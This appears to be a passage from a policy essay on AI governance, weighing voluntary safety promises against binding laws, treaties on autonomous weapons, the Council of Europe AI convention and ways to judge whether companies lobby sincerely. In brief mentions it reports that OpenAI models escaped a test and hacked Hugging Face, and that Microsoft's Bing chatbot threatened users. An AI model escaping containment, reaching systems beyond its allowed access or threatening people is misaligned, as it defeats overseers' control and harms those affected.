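This argument works less well for other military powers. China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were not among the first 31 endorsers, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*. Of the three treaty opponents van Rooijen named, only the United States was on that list. The declaration mostly attracted American allies, and many of them were willing to go further. France, Germany and Ireland endorsed it and later joined the call for negotiations, so endorsing a declaration need not reduce a government's interest in a treaty.

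The argument is also weaker when the United States makes it. Another country, such as Ireland, can reasonably say that it accepts a declaration because the United States will not ratify anything stronger, but the United States can't use its own refusal as an excuse unless it has a good reason for refusing.

The US government has reasons for opposing a treaty that bans autonomous weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested two of them on 1,202 American adults: that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties, and that a treaty could give an advantage to enemies who ignored it. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty convincing. After reading the arguments on both sides, 74% still wanted the United States to work for a ban, enforced by an international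 agency. The respondents came from online panels and had read a briefing, so the result does not show what voters think unprompted, but it gives little support to the idea that the American public would reject a treaty.

The worry about enemies is the more serious of the two arguments. A treaty would also need a way to verify compliance, which is difficult because the same drone can attack with or without a human decision, depending on its software. A declaration does not solve that problem, but it commits governments to less, so they lose less if their rivals cheat.

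Governments that want a treaty can proceed without the objectors. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of its members, at least 65, can call a negotiating conference open to all countries. The 70 members that supported negotiations in September would be enough, if they were all willing to bypass the consensus rule. They could also leave the CCW, as governments did in the Oslo Process, which produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions without the United States or Russia. Rauf expects the governments most eager for a treaty to consider this if the next two years of talks fail.

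A treaty among willing countries is also limited, because its members can leave. When the General Assembly voted in December 2025 to support the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, several countries reportedly intended to withdraw from that treaty. But withdrawing from a treaty is a formal, public act, whereas a government can abandon a political declaration without telling anyone.

Supporters of a treaty also have reason to worry about its contents. The CCW's members could agree in 2028 on a binding protocol of general principles, after Russia and the United States had removed the parts they disliked.

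### The Council of Europe convention

Negotiators can make a treaty binding while leaving its most important duties optional, as they did with the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which covers civilian AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. The first signers included the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU.

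The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States, which took part as an observer, led the effort to limit the convention to public bodies, leaving each country to decide whether to extend it to companies. The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted it to cover companies as well. Article 3 contains their compromise, which works as follows:

1. Each country must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.
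2. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies' AI.
3. It declares how it will do this, either by applying the convention's duties to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

The convention doesn't define which measures are appropriate, so a country could argue that it had met its duty by encouraging companies to make voluntary commitments, like those made at the White House. Its AI companies would then have no new legal duty, even though the country was bound by the treaty.

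The convention's article on prohibitions requires each country to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that makes the assessment and decides to ban nothing has complied. The convention also excludes national defence, so it does not apply to autonomous weapons.

In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention combines high obligation with low precision and little delegation. Member countries report to a conference of the parties, and no court can hear a complaint that a country has broken the convention. As with a nonbinding promise, a government can therefore gain credit for joining a binding AI treaty without having to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. It may gain more credit than it would from a declaration, since the public is likely to assume that a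 treaty requires something definite. Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's draft federal bill, that a weak law could forestall a stronger one, applies here too.

The convention still requires countries that ratify it to set up oversight bodies and to give people ways to complain when public authorities use AI to allocate benefits or police them. A government that wants to regulate companies can also apply all of the convention's duties to them.

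The compromise on companies helped to win the American signature, but a country that signs a treaty is not bound by it until it ratifies. Within five months, President Trump had replaced the administration that signed, and his administration would reject global governance of AI. The other governments had weakened the convention for every country in order to include the United States.

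## The case for preferring flexible rules

A company can sign a safety promise and oppose a law with the same content without meaning to deceive anyone. It may believe that, while a technology is new, promises it can revise will protect people better than a statute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests this explanation of the Seoul promises. It argues that companies that endorse a light-touch text may want to keep control of decisions that depend on their own products and business models, rather than to do as little as possible about safety.

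The argument runs as follows:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes.
2. Regulators do not yet know which safety measures work.
3. A law that requires the wrong measures is hard to repeal.
4. Companies can revise promises quickly, and promises can cross borders.
5. So, for now, promises are better than laws.

There is a good deal of truth in the first four claims. The conclusion is weaker, mainly because laws can be flexible too.

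### Statutes that fall behind

Legal scholars call the gap between technology and law the pacing problem. Marchant (2019) argued in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI develops too fast for traditional regulation, cuts across industries and agencies, and creates risks that no agency is responsible for. Governments also hesitate to slow an industry in which they are competing with other countries.

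Attempts to define which models a law should cover support this claim. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises laws that apply to models above some threshold, because the frontier is in "constant and rapid motion". In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that was reportedly cheap to train. Probably in response, New York's legislators added a provision to a version of the RAISE Act to cover distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones. CSIS points out that the provision would have missed equally dangerous small models made in other ways. The legislators later removed the provision.

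However, a legislature can let officials update a law. The EU's AI Act sets a computing threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, but the European AI Office can extend those duties to models below it. *Radical Optionality*, a 2026 essay on AI regulation, similarly recommends definitions that regulators can change faster than a statute can be amended.

Rapid change also makes waiting more dangerous. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that institutions often fail to grasp exponential trends until it is too late to respond well. The International Energy Agency, for example, kept predicting for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off. A government that waits to see what AI can do may have less time to react than it expects.

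### Acting before anyone knows what works

The classic statement of this difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", as Collingridge put it in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

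Opponents of early regulation can cite the lack of knowledge, but the dilemma also counts against waiting. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology gathers supporters with an interest in keeping it as it is. The super PACs that AI investors and executives have funded are an early sign of this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, also stresses the importance of acting early, while policymakers can still build "flexible but robust" frameworks.

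According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted societies to prefer decisions that they could easily reverse, keep alternatives available and go on scrutinising technologies after adopting them. He did not recommend waiting. His approach favours AI laws that officials can easily amend. It also counts against publishing the weights of a potentially dangerous model, since nobody can take them back.

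Past experience is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how industrial democracies controlled much of the pollution from new technologies because the pollutants were already familiar. They also made nuclear power and aviation safe with several layers of protection. In both industries, the risks were concentrated in systems run by technically competent organisations.

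Frontier AI is similar in that a few expert companies build the most powerful models. But its dangers are less well understood, and the article lists "weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest risks to manage. It also warns that letting regulation catch up later works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. The governments at Bletchley were worried about catastrophes, which may leave no time to catch up.

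Waiting does not guarantee a better-informed law either. Marchant expected that a disaster might provoke a drastic, poorly designed response. The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not follow a disaster, but it shows how abruptly a government can act when it has no statute designed for the problem.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the best answer to the claim that regulators know too little. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce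 the missing evidence.

Companies do not always volunteer that evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Casper and colleagues note that the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. They list 15 measures that would help governments learn about AI risks, such as registering models and reporting incidents. In February 2025 they found that the EU had nine of these fully in place, while Britain and the United States each had only one, a government AI institute.

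The Seoul promise contains both process duties, which are to test models and publish a framework, and a substantive duty to withhold a dangerous model. A signer that thinks regulators know too little therefore has a reason to oppose SB 1047's ban on releasing certain models, but not its requirement to test them and keep records. The signer may fear that the records will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

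### Rules, standards and mistakes

Thierer (2022), writing about emerging technology in general, counts the "near-permanence of regulation" among the reasons to rely on soft law. The worry is reasonable, since a law that requires an obsolete test wastes safety staff's time until someone changes it. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht treats the EU's AI Act as a warning against regulating too early. EU legislators had to rework their draft in 2023 to cover generative models. Yet Leicht was glad that a proposed US moratorium on AI regulation failed, because governments might need to act urgently at any point.

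Legislators can limit the damage by writing laws that expire. In *Experimental Rules*, Gubler (2014) proposes rules that end automatically and are designed to generate data while in force. If a testing requirement lasted three years, legislators would have to vote again to keep it, and by then they could see what the tests had found. Even ordinary statutes are less permanent than the argument implies, as the EU showed when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026.

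The consequences of a mistake also depend on how specific a law is. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave that to be decided after people have acted. A speed limit is a rule in this narrower sense, while a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and to apply in court. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires.

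A detailed rule is worth the effort of writing if many people face the same situation many times. In frontier AI, a few companies release a small number of major models and the relevant details soon change, so Kaplow's reasoning seems to favour standards for now. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" was a standard. The usual drawback of standards is that a company may learn what one required only after it has acted, and Anthropic's fear that officials would second-guess its safety plan reflects this.

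But Kaplow was comparing two kinds of binding law, so the reasons for preferring a standard to a rule do not justify preferring a promise to either.

### What promises do better

Marchant lists several advantages of soft law. Organisations can adopt and revise it without a government's rulemaking process, try several approaches at once and deal with problems outside any agency's authority. It can also apply internationally. At Seoul, companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to one text, which no single legislature could have required of all of them. However, eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed had still not published a safety framework in September 2026. Companies can also weaken their promises as easily as they can improve them, as the revisions to their frameworks show.

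Marchant admits most of this. He calls soft law a "second best" solution because only responsible companies comply, and he accepts that companies sometimes use it for whitewashing. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he reported that about two-thirds of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI in a database had no public mechanism to ensure they kept their promises. More effective programmes had outside pressure behind them. Leading journals, for example, require stem cell researchers to follow agreed standards in order to publish.

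Marchant also thinks that voluntary standards for self-driving cars could work because companies want to avoid formal regulation, which might cost them more. If so, a company that defeats every bill gives its competitors one less reason to keep their promises. His argument supports using soft law while hard law is missing, but not trying to prevent hard law.

### Laws that leave the details open

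Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues accept much of the case for flexibility in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). They assume that AI risks change quickly and are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers know more than regulators. But they assume too that competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety, so they do not conclude that governments should rely on promises.

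Instead, they want legislators to start by requiring broad outcomes, such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Developers would decide how to achieve them, and regulators would check their choices and correct inadequate ones. Meanwhile, regulators would urgently hire experts, and the requirements would become more specific as good practices emerged. Some requirements, such as what developers must report about a model, could be specific from the start. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) also finds that open-ended legal standards may, on balance, work better than prescriptive ones.

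The EU's AI Act already works roughly this way. It requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS explains that legislators kept these duties broad because the technology was so new, and left the details to the code of practice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a US law that would also track changes in the pace of AI development. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated AI research, and disclose material changes within four business days (ARI, 2026). ARI considers automated research the capability most likely to make AI advance too quickly for any fixed schedule of standards reviews.

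Flexible rules need capable regulators. Schuett and colleagues concede that broad principles cost more to enforce and give companies less certainty than specific rules. If a regulator lacks the expertise to challenge a company's safety plan, it may approve whatever the company proposes.

Flexibility is also possible without a statute, but it comes with conditions. *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2011) describes a system in which participants set provisional goals together and each organisation pursues them in its own way. In return, each must report regularly on its performance and let its peers compare its results with those of others. The participants then revise the goals and methods based on what they learn.

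Sabel and Zeitlin include private schemes, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's certification of sustainable forestry. The Seoul signers are similarly free to choose their methods, but the text they signed sets no schedule for performance reports and requires no peer review. A company that believes in learning by experiment could accept both requirements without waiting for a legislature to act.

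### Four positions that sound alike

People who say they prefer flexible rules may want no new law, no law yet, a law at another level of government, or a law in another form. None of these positions contradicts the wording of the Seoul promise, because the signers did not agree to support legislation. But they did agree that some risks are serious enough to justify withholding a model, and some of these positions are hard to reconcile with that.

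Bullock (2026) describes libertarian-minded writers who would limit government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself. Someone who signed nothing can hold this view consistently, but a Seoul signer would have to explain why a risk it considers intolerable in its own models should be left to a competitor's discretion. CSIS makes a similar point about Anthropic's Mythos model, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted it to vetted organisations in April 2026. Another company might have released it for commercial reasons.

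Arguing that it is too early for a law is easier to reconcile with the promise. An opinion article in China Daily (2026) argued that regulating in response to Mythos would be premature and that governments should monitor developments. Meta, one of the signers, took a similar position when it objected that SB 1047 relied on standards nobody had yet written. This objection was consistent with Meta's promise, at least until its own framework was due in February 2025.

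OpenAI's preference for federal regulation over SB 1047 is the obvious example of a company wanting law at a different level of government. This fits the Seoul promise if the company supports a federal law with the same content. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would test this. CSIS reports that it combines safety duties like those in state laws with a three-year federal preemption of state laws on AI development. A signer that supports the whole bill is asking Congress to make much of its promise binding, while one that supports only the preemption would leave the promise unenforceable at both the state and federal levels.

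A company may also accept legislation but disagree about its form. Transparency laws require companies to disclose what they do, liability laws make them pay for harm, and licensing laws require them to get permission first. Each could enforce part of the Seoul promise. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, proposes a looser arrangement in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, in which a federally overseen, industry-backed organisation would set safety standards for frontier models and verify "independent, voluntary audits". This is compatible with the Seoul promise and could improve on it, because companies would share standards instead of each choosing its own. But because the audits would be voluntary, a developer could presumably decline one.

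### A condition or a date

Anyone who says promises are better "for now" should be able to say when that will change. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks", meaning the risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Nobody can tell when the world has met this condition. Casper and colleagues, who quote Casado, make the same complaint about a group of academics who proposed four milestones for AI policy. The milestones were so vague that existing reports arguably already met them.

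A useful condition is one that outsiders can check and the company does not control. A company that thinks no reliable safety tests exist could name a body, such as the federal testing centre CAISI, and agree to accept its tests as a legal requirement once they are ready. If it thinks regulators lack expertise, it could support paying for more. OpenAI did something close to this in 2024, when it endorsed a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress.

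A date is a simpler condition for supporting a binding rule. The Seoul signers gave themselves until February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. They could have added that the rest would support a law requiring publication if any signer missed the deadline. With eight signers still lacking a framework, that condition would have been met.

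## How to tell a strategy from a principle

The fourth premise of the safety-washing charge is that the signer opposed binding rules to avoid being bound, not because it believed flexible rules work better. One act of opposition cannot establish this, because a sincere signer that thinks the law would work badly may oppose the same bill as a strategic signer that wants to avoid being bound. They may even give legislators the same arguments, since the strategic signer has an incentive to use the sincere one's.

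Over several years and several bills, however, the two should behave differently.

### Five tests of motive

| Question | What a sincere signer would probably do | What a strategic signer would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Does it back any enforceable rule? | Support at least one law that could punish it for breaking part of its promise | Find a reason to reject each one |
| Do its objections change once legislators amend the bill to meet them? | Drop them, and perhaps support the bill | Replace them with new ones |
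| Does it say the same in private as in public? | Mostly | Praise regulation in public and ask for less of it in private |
| Does it keep its promise when that is costly? | Usually, or admit that it has not | Reinterpret the promise or quietly change it |
| Does it oppose federal and state rules alike? | Support the same duties at the level of government it prefers | Oppose whichever government is about to act |

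The answer to the first question depends on what counts as an enforceable rule. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter that, at a minimum, the government rather than companies should set mandatory safety standards, independent audits should be compulsory, and states should remain free to go further (ARI, 2026). California's SB 53 would fail this test because companies write their own frameworks under it. The groups' minimum is a reasonable standard for judging a law, but it is too strict for judging motive, since a company that accepts fines for breaking its own framework is willing to be bound by something. A company's support for a bill is also better evidence of principle before the vote, when it helps the bill pass and may annoy the company's allies, than after the bill has passed, when it requires almost no sacrifice.

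The most informative test is whether a company still opposes a bill after legislators amend it to address the company's stated objections. But legislators rarely grant everything a company asks for, so even a sincere company may have remaining objections. It can make its position easier to judge by publishing the changes that would win its support.

Private lobbying is harder to use as evidence because outsiders see little of it. People tend to leak documents that embarrass a company, so the leaked ones are not a fair sample. A company may also propose weaker rules in private than it supports in public because its lobbyists think nothing stronger can pass.

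Companies acting from strategy and companies acting from principle will both keep a promise that requires no sacrifice, so only cases that require one help to tell them apart. Even those cases mainly show whether a company meant its promise, and are weaker evidence of why it opposes a law.

A company that objects to state rules because it prefers federal ones should be able to name a federal law it would accept. Merely asking Congress to override state rules does not pass this test.

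### A worked example

The numbers in this example do not describe any real company. The method is to start with the odds that a signer is strategic and multiply them by how much more likely each piece of evidence is if the signer is strategic than if the signer is sincere.

1. Start at even odds, 1 to 1, so there is a 50% chance that the signer is strategic.
2. The signer opposes a same-content law, meaning one that requires what it has already promised. Suppose a strategic signer would do this with probability 0.8 and a sincere one with probability 0.4. The evidence is twice as likely from a strategic signer, so the odds become 2 to 1, or 67%.
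3. The signer then backs another enforceable bill. If the probabilities are 0.2 for a strategic signer and 0.6 for a sincere one, this is a third as likely from a strategic signer. The odds fall to 2 to 3, or 40%.
4. If the signer instead never backs one, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. The odds double to 4 to 1, or 80%.

Opposing the first bill raised suspicion only moderately, from 50% to 67%. What the company did next made the difference between 40% and 80%.

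All of these inputs are uncertain, because nobody has a set of companies with known motives in which to measure how often strategic or sincere signers oppose a bill. The starting odds matter just as much, as the next table shows for three observers who differ only in those odds.

| Chance of being strategic at the start | After opposing the law | Then backs another bill | Never backs one |
|---|---|---|---|
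| 20% | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 40% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% | 94% |

Someone who already distrusts the company will still think it is probably acting strategically after it backs an enforceable bill. The calculation cannot settle their disagreement with a more trusting observer, but it shows that they disagree about the company's general character rather than about the bill.

Multiplying the numbers is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the motive is known, and they usually aren't. A sincere company that dislikes state laws in general may oppose the first bill and decline to back the second for the same reason. If sincere signers that opposed the first bill back another with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, then backing one lowers the odds only to 1 to 1, or 50%, instead of 40%.

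The mistake grows when critics list many bills. If a company opposes three, and each is taken to double the odds that it is acting strategically, the chance that it is rises from 50% to 89%. But if it opposed all three because of one policy, such as a preference for federal law, the second and third add little evidence, and the figure should stay near 67%. The example also leaves out companies that are partly strategic and partly sincere, as many probably are.

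### Support for rules as a competitive weapon

Backing a law is weaker evidence of sincerity if the company expects the law to hurt its competitors more than itself. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs". If every developer had to buy a $5 million audit, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, while a startup might give up. The larger company could therefore want the rule even if it didn't care about safety.

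Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, were harsher. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, and called the leading laboratories' plans for a joint standards organisation "cartelization".

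This suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would let each company save money without losing customers to the others. But a company that was frightened of its own models would also want its competitors to slow down with it, so the details of a proposal are more revealing. OpenAI's request to Congress, set out in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), would apply frontier safety requirements to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and exempt startups, so it would be a poor way to hurt small rivals. It could still help OpenAI against a large rival with fewer safety staff. One test of whether a company wants a rule for its competitive effect is whether it keeps supporting the rule after legislators remove that advantage.

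To apply the objection to the worked example, suppose strategic signers back other enforceable bills 50% of the time instead of 20%. Backing one then lowers the chance that a signer is strategic only from 67% to 63%, so the endorsement provides almost no evidence.

A company that seeks strict rules to burden its rivals is not safety-washing, because it is asking to be bound by the same rules. The charge fits better when a company backs a weak law to keep out a stronger one, since it may be trying to avoid the duties that matter most.

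### OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain

OpenAI's record has changed so much that a single verdict would be misleading. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws and proposed a voluntary federal framework that, according to Fortune (2025), would not set rules. If OpenAI had objected only to state regulation, it could have asked for binding federal rules instead. These proposals, along with its opposition to SB 1047 and its failure to suggest amendments, fit a strategic signer better than a sincere one.

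By July 2026 OpenAI was supporting binding state laws. The industry's push for friendly federal legislation was failing, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, and Lehane had turned to what he calls reverse federalism, in which enough states pass similar laws that Congress can eventually adopt them as a national standard. Illinois's version requires outside audits as well as the reporting that California and New York require. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a critic of OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed it. By September OpenAI was also backing federal audit bills.

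That month OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, but this is much weaker evidence than the support for compulsory audits in Illinois. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom had signed two of them the day before, Stanciuc reported. By Lehane's description, one sets up a process for approving independent risk assessors, another regulates auditors, and a third makes companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards. Only the fourth, on children's use of companion chatbots, puts duties on companies like OpenAI, and it has little to do with what they promised at Seoul.

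OpenAI said it had reconsidered some of the four bills because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. In August it had also asked California to strengthen SB 53, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A sincere company would want stricter rules after such an incident, but so might a strategic one that expected legislators to act anyway and wanted to influence what they wrote. Four days before the September endorsements, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI was enlarging its policy team as bipartisan efforts to regulate AI intensified. Because the danger and the political pressure grew at the same time, we can't tell from the timing whether OpenAI was being sincere or strategic.

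Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is generous. While the legislature was considering the bill, he asked California to accept other schemes in place of its own requirements, and Constantin says OpenAI once fought it. OpenAI also does not welcome everything states might add. In July 2026, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* urged states to pass laws that mirror one another and warned against "policy creep". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, concluded that OpenAI consistently wants to write the rules itself. Since mid-2026, that explanation has fit better than a determination to avoid all binding rules.

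Anthropic does better on the tests that concern legislation. It came to favour SB 1047 after legislators amended the bill, and it endorsed SB 53 despite preferring a federal law. A company trying to avoid binding rules would have had little reason to do either, unless it expected to gain on its rivals.

Anthropic's record is weaker on private lobbying and on keeping its own promises. When its draft federal bill leaked in October 2026, the backlash put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. The leak is some evidence that Anthropic was asking for less in private than its public image suggested, though its lobbyists may have asked only for what they thought could pass. Anthropic had also dropped its costly commitment to pause training, though it did so openly. Its support for some binding law therefore looks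 sincere, but its promises about its own conduct have been less dependable.

The tests can show whether the British government's stated reasons for delay are the real ones. Ministers have given a new reason each time for not introducing the AI law that Labour promised, which is a bad sign. They have cited copyright law, the need for an international agreement first, and the danger of losing access to American models. But the government does back an enforceable rule, since its cyber security bill could let it require companies to test their models. Officials' reported fears about losing access also match the business secretary's public statements. Britain's dependence on foreign companies explains this record better than either a belief in flexible rules or a wish for undeserved credit.

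### Promises that only a sincere signer would accept

Judging motives from a company's record takes years. The people who draft a promise can speed this up by including terms that only a sincere signer would accept. Economists call this screening. An insurer that cannot tell careful drivers from careless ones may offer a cheaper policy that makes drivers pay more of the cost of any accident. Careful drivers are more likely to choose it, so their choice helps the insurer identify them.

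Outside verification could do the same for a safety promise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the goodwill from signing is worth 10 units to any company. A company that intends to keep its promise would lose 3 units in staff time and secrecy by letting inspectors in. A company that intends to cut corners would lose 15, because the inspectors would expose it, so only the first company would sign. If the honest company stood to lose 12 units, neither would sign, so the terms have to keep an honest company's losses below what it gains from signing.

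An expiry date limits how long a signer can use the promise politically. The promise might lapse after three years unless the signers renewed it and published evidence of how they had kept it. A company that regards promises as a stopgap until legislators know more would lose little, while one that wanted a lasting argument against legislation would lose that argument when the promise expired.

The most direct term would be a duty not to lobby against writing the promise into law, but it may screen out the wrong companies. A company that sincerely believes a statute would lock in bad tests could not accept the duty without giving up its view. It would be fairer to make each signer publish, when it signs, the conditions under which it would accept a law with the same content as the promise, and commit not to oppose a bill that met them. A company with principled objections could then keep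 them, but no signer could invent new objections whenever legislators dealt with the old ones.

### Lobbying conditions in climate promises

Climate campaigners have already tried attaching lobbying conditions to voluntary promises. Race to Zero is a UN-backed campaign for companies, investors, cities and other organisations that promise to reach net zero by cutting their greenhouse gas emissions as far as possible and removing as much as they still emit. *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022) sets the minimum terms for members. From June 2022, new members had 12 months to align their "external policy and engagement", including their membership of associations, with halving global emissions by 2030 and reaching net zero by 2050. The terms applied to existing members a year later. Calling for suitable regulation was optional. The campaign said it was developing a way to remove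 members that persistently failed to comply.

In November 2022 the UN High-Level Expert Group on net-zero commitments made similar recommendations for all companies, investors, cities and regions with such promises. It said they should lobby for climate action, not against it. They should also disclose which trade associations they belong to, press those associations to support climate action, and be prepared to leave any that refuse. Each organisation should publish a plan for meeting its target, explain how third parties would verify it, report progress every year and update the plan every five years. The plan should also name the policies and regulations the organisation needs to cut its emissions. A similar term in an AI promise would require each signer to say which laws it would support.

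Such conditions can be harder for small members to meet. PRI, an investor network, supported requiring disclosure of lobbying and trade association memberships, but noted that some smaller investors lack the staff to engage in public policy. A small organisation may decline to sign for lack of resources rather than in bad faith.

The Race to Zero campaign soon lost some of its influence over the largest financial companies. In October 2022 the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a coalition of more than 550 financial firms, stopped requiring its members to join the campaign (Binnie and Kerber, 2022, *Mark Carney-led grouping drops U.N. climate initiative requirement*). Mark Carney, the alliance's co-chair, told Jessop of Reuters that members feared liability under antitrust law. Energy Monitor reported that Race to Zero had already removed an explicit reference to "no new coal" because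 of such concerns. The alliance's change shows a weakness of screening, because firms could leave the stricter scheme and still belong to a prominent net-zero alliance. The dispute was about fossil fuels rather than lobbying, so it does not show that the lobbying condition drove anyone away.

A year later, many companies were still lobbying against the policies their targets would require. InfluenceMap's *Net Zero Greenwash* (2023) used the UN group's guidance to assess almost 300 of the world's largest companies. It classed a company as at risk of "net zero greenwash" if it had a net-zero or similar target but did not sufficiently support climate policy, either directly or through its trade associations. This applied to 58% of all the companies, or about two-thirds of those with a target. It rated the risk "significant" for 21.5% of the companies, because their lobbying conflicted with the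 goals of the Paris Agreement. The number of web pages on which a company used net-zero language was almost unrelated to how it lobbied (a correlation of 0.11).

These figures do not measure compliance with Race to Zero's condition, since InfluenceMap did not limit its sample to members. They also do not show what the companies would have done without the UN guidance. *Integrity Matters* (2024), a later progress report by the UN group's chair, cited InfluenceMap's finding that 41 large companies met its criteria for leadership in climate lobbying, up from 27 a year earlier. But fewer than 10% of the companies InfluenceMap assessed had fully aligned their lobbying with the Paris Agreement, and about a quarter were misaligned.

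Climate Action 100+ (2025), an investor group that presses the highest-emitting companies to change, found that direct lobbying had stopped improving after several years of steady progress, while alignment through trade associations had slipped by 2%. By then, some of the promises were also weakening. *Fund climate group drops some targets after US backlash* (Jessop, 2025) reported that a leading coalition of asset managers had dropped some of its targets for members, months after BlackRock, the investment company, left under American political pressure. A lobbying condition gives outsiders a standard for judging signers, but signers can leave to avoid it.

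## Whether voluntary action weakens support for laws

The fifth premise of the safety-washing charge is that the promise led to fewer or weaker binding laws. That can happen only if people who might have demanded a law, such as voters, campaigners or officials, give up or settle for less because of the promise. Economists have modelled this effect and political scientists have tested it in experiments, mostly on environmental policy.

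### Why companies act before a law passes

Forestalling means using voluntary action to make a new law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats it as a way of keeping consumers out of politics. Consumers who want a law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby, and they will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the effort. If companies voluntarily cut pollution enough, a law would bring too little further improvement to justify a campaign.

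Suppose consumers could spend 20 on a campaign and win a law worth 50 to them, for a net gain of 30. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 31, the law would add only 19, which is less than the campaign would cost. The consumers therefore don't campaign, and they have 31, slightly more than the 30 they would have gained by winning the law. The companies avoid the law's remaining requirements, and nobody pays for a campaign.

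In this model, forestalling laws can leave society better off because companies keep consumers out of politics by making them better off. An established firm in ordinary business, by contrast, keeps competitors out of its market by making entry less profitable for them.

The result holds only if consumers know what the voluntary action is worth and can start a campaign later if the companies stop. Maxwell and his co-authors tested part of their theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals, where both conditions roughly held because a federal law already required factories to report their releases. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced their releases more where that threat had grown.

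That is good evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation, but it doesn't show that their response made laws less likely. Companies may also have had other reasons to pollute less in places with many conservationists, such as pressure from customers or employees.

AI safety promises meet the two conditions less well. Outsiders usually cannot tell how carefully a company tests its models, and a campaign that began after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

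### A worked example

The effect on the public depends on how much the promise achieves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed AI safety law has a 40% chance of passing and would cost companies 100 and bring the public benefits worth 150. The companies can make a promise that costs them 10 and cuts the law's chance of passing to 15%. If the law passes anyway, the promise adds no public benefit, because the law already covers what the companies promised.

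Without the promise, the companies' expected cost is 40% of 100, or 40. With it, they pay 10 and face a 15% chance of paying another 100, so their expected cost is 25. They therefore have a financial reason to make the promise even if they care nothing about safety.

The public's expected benefit without a promise is 40% of 150, or 60. With a promise, it is 15% of 150 plus 85% of the promise's value.

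| | No promise | Promise worth 30 | Promise worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Companies' expected cost | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Public's expected benefit | 60 | 48 | 73.5 |
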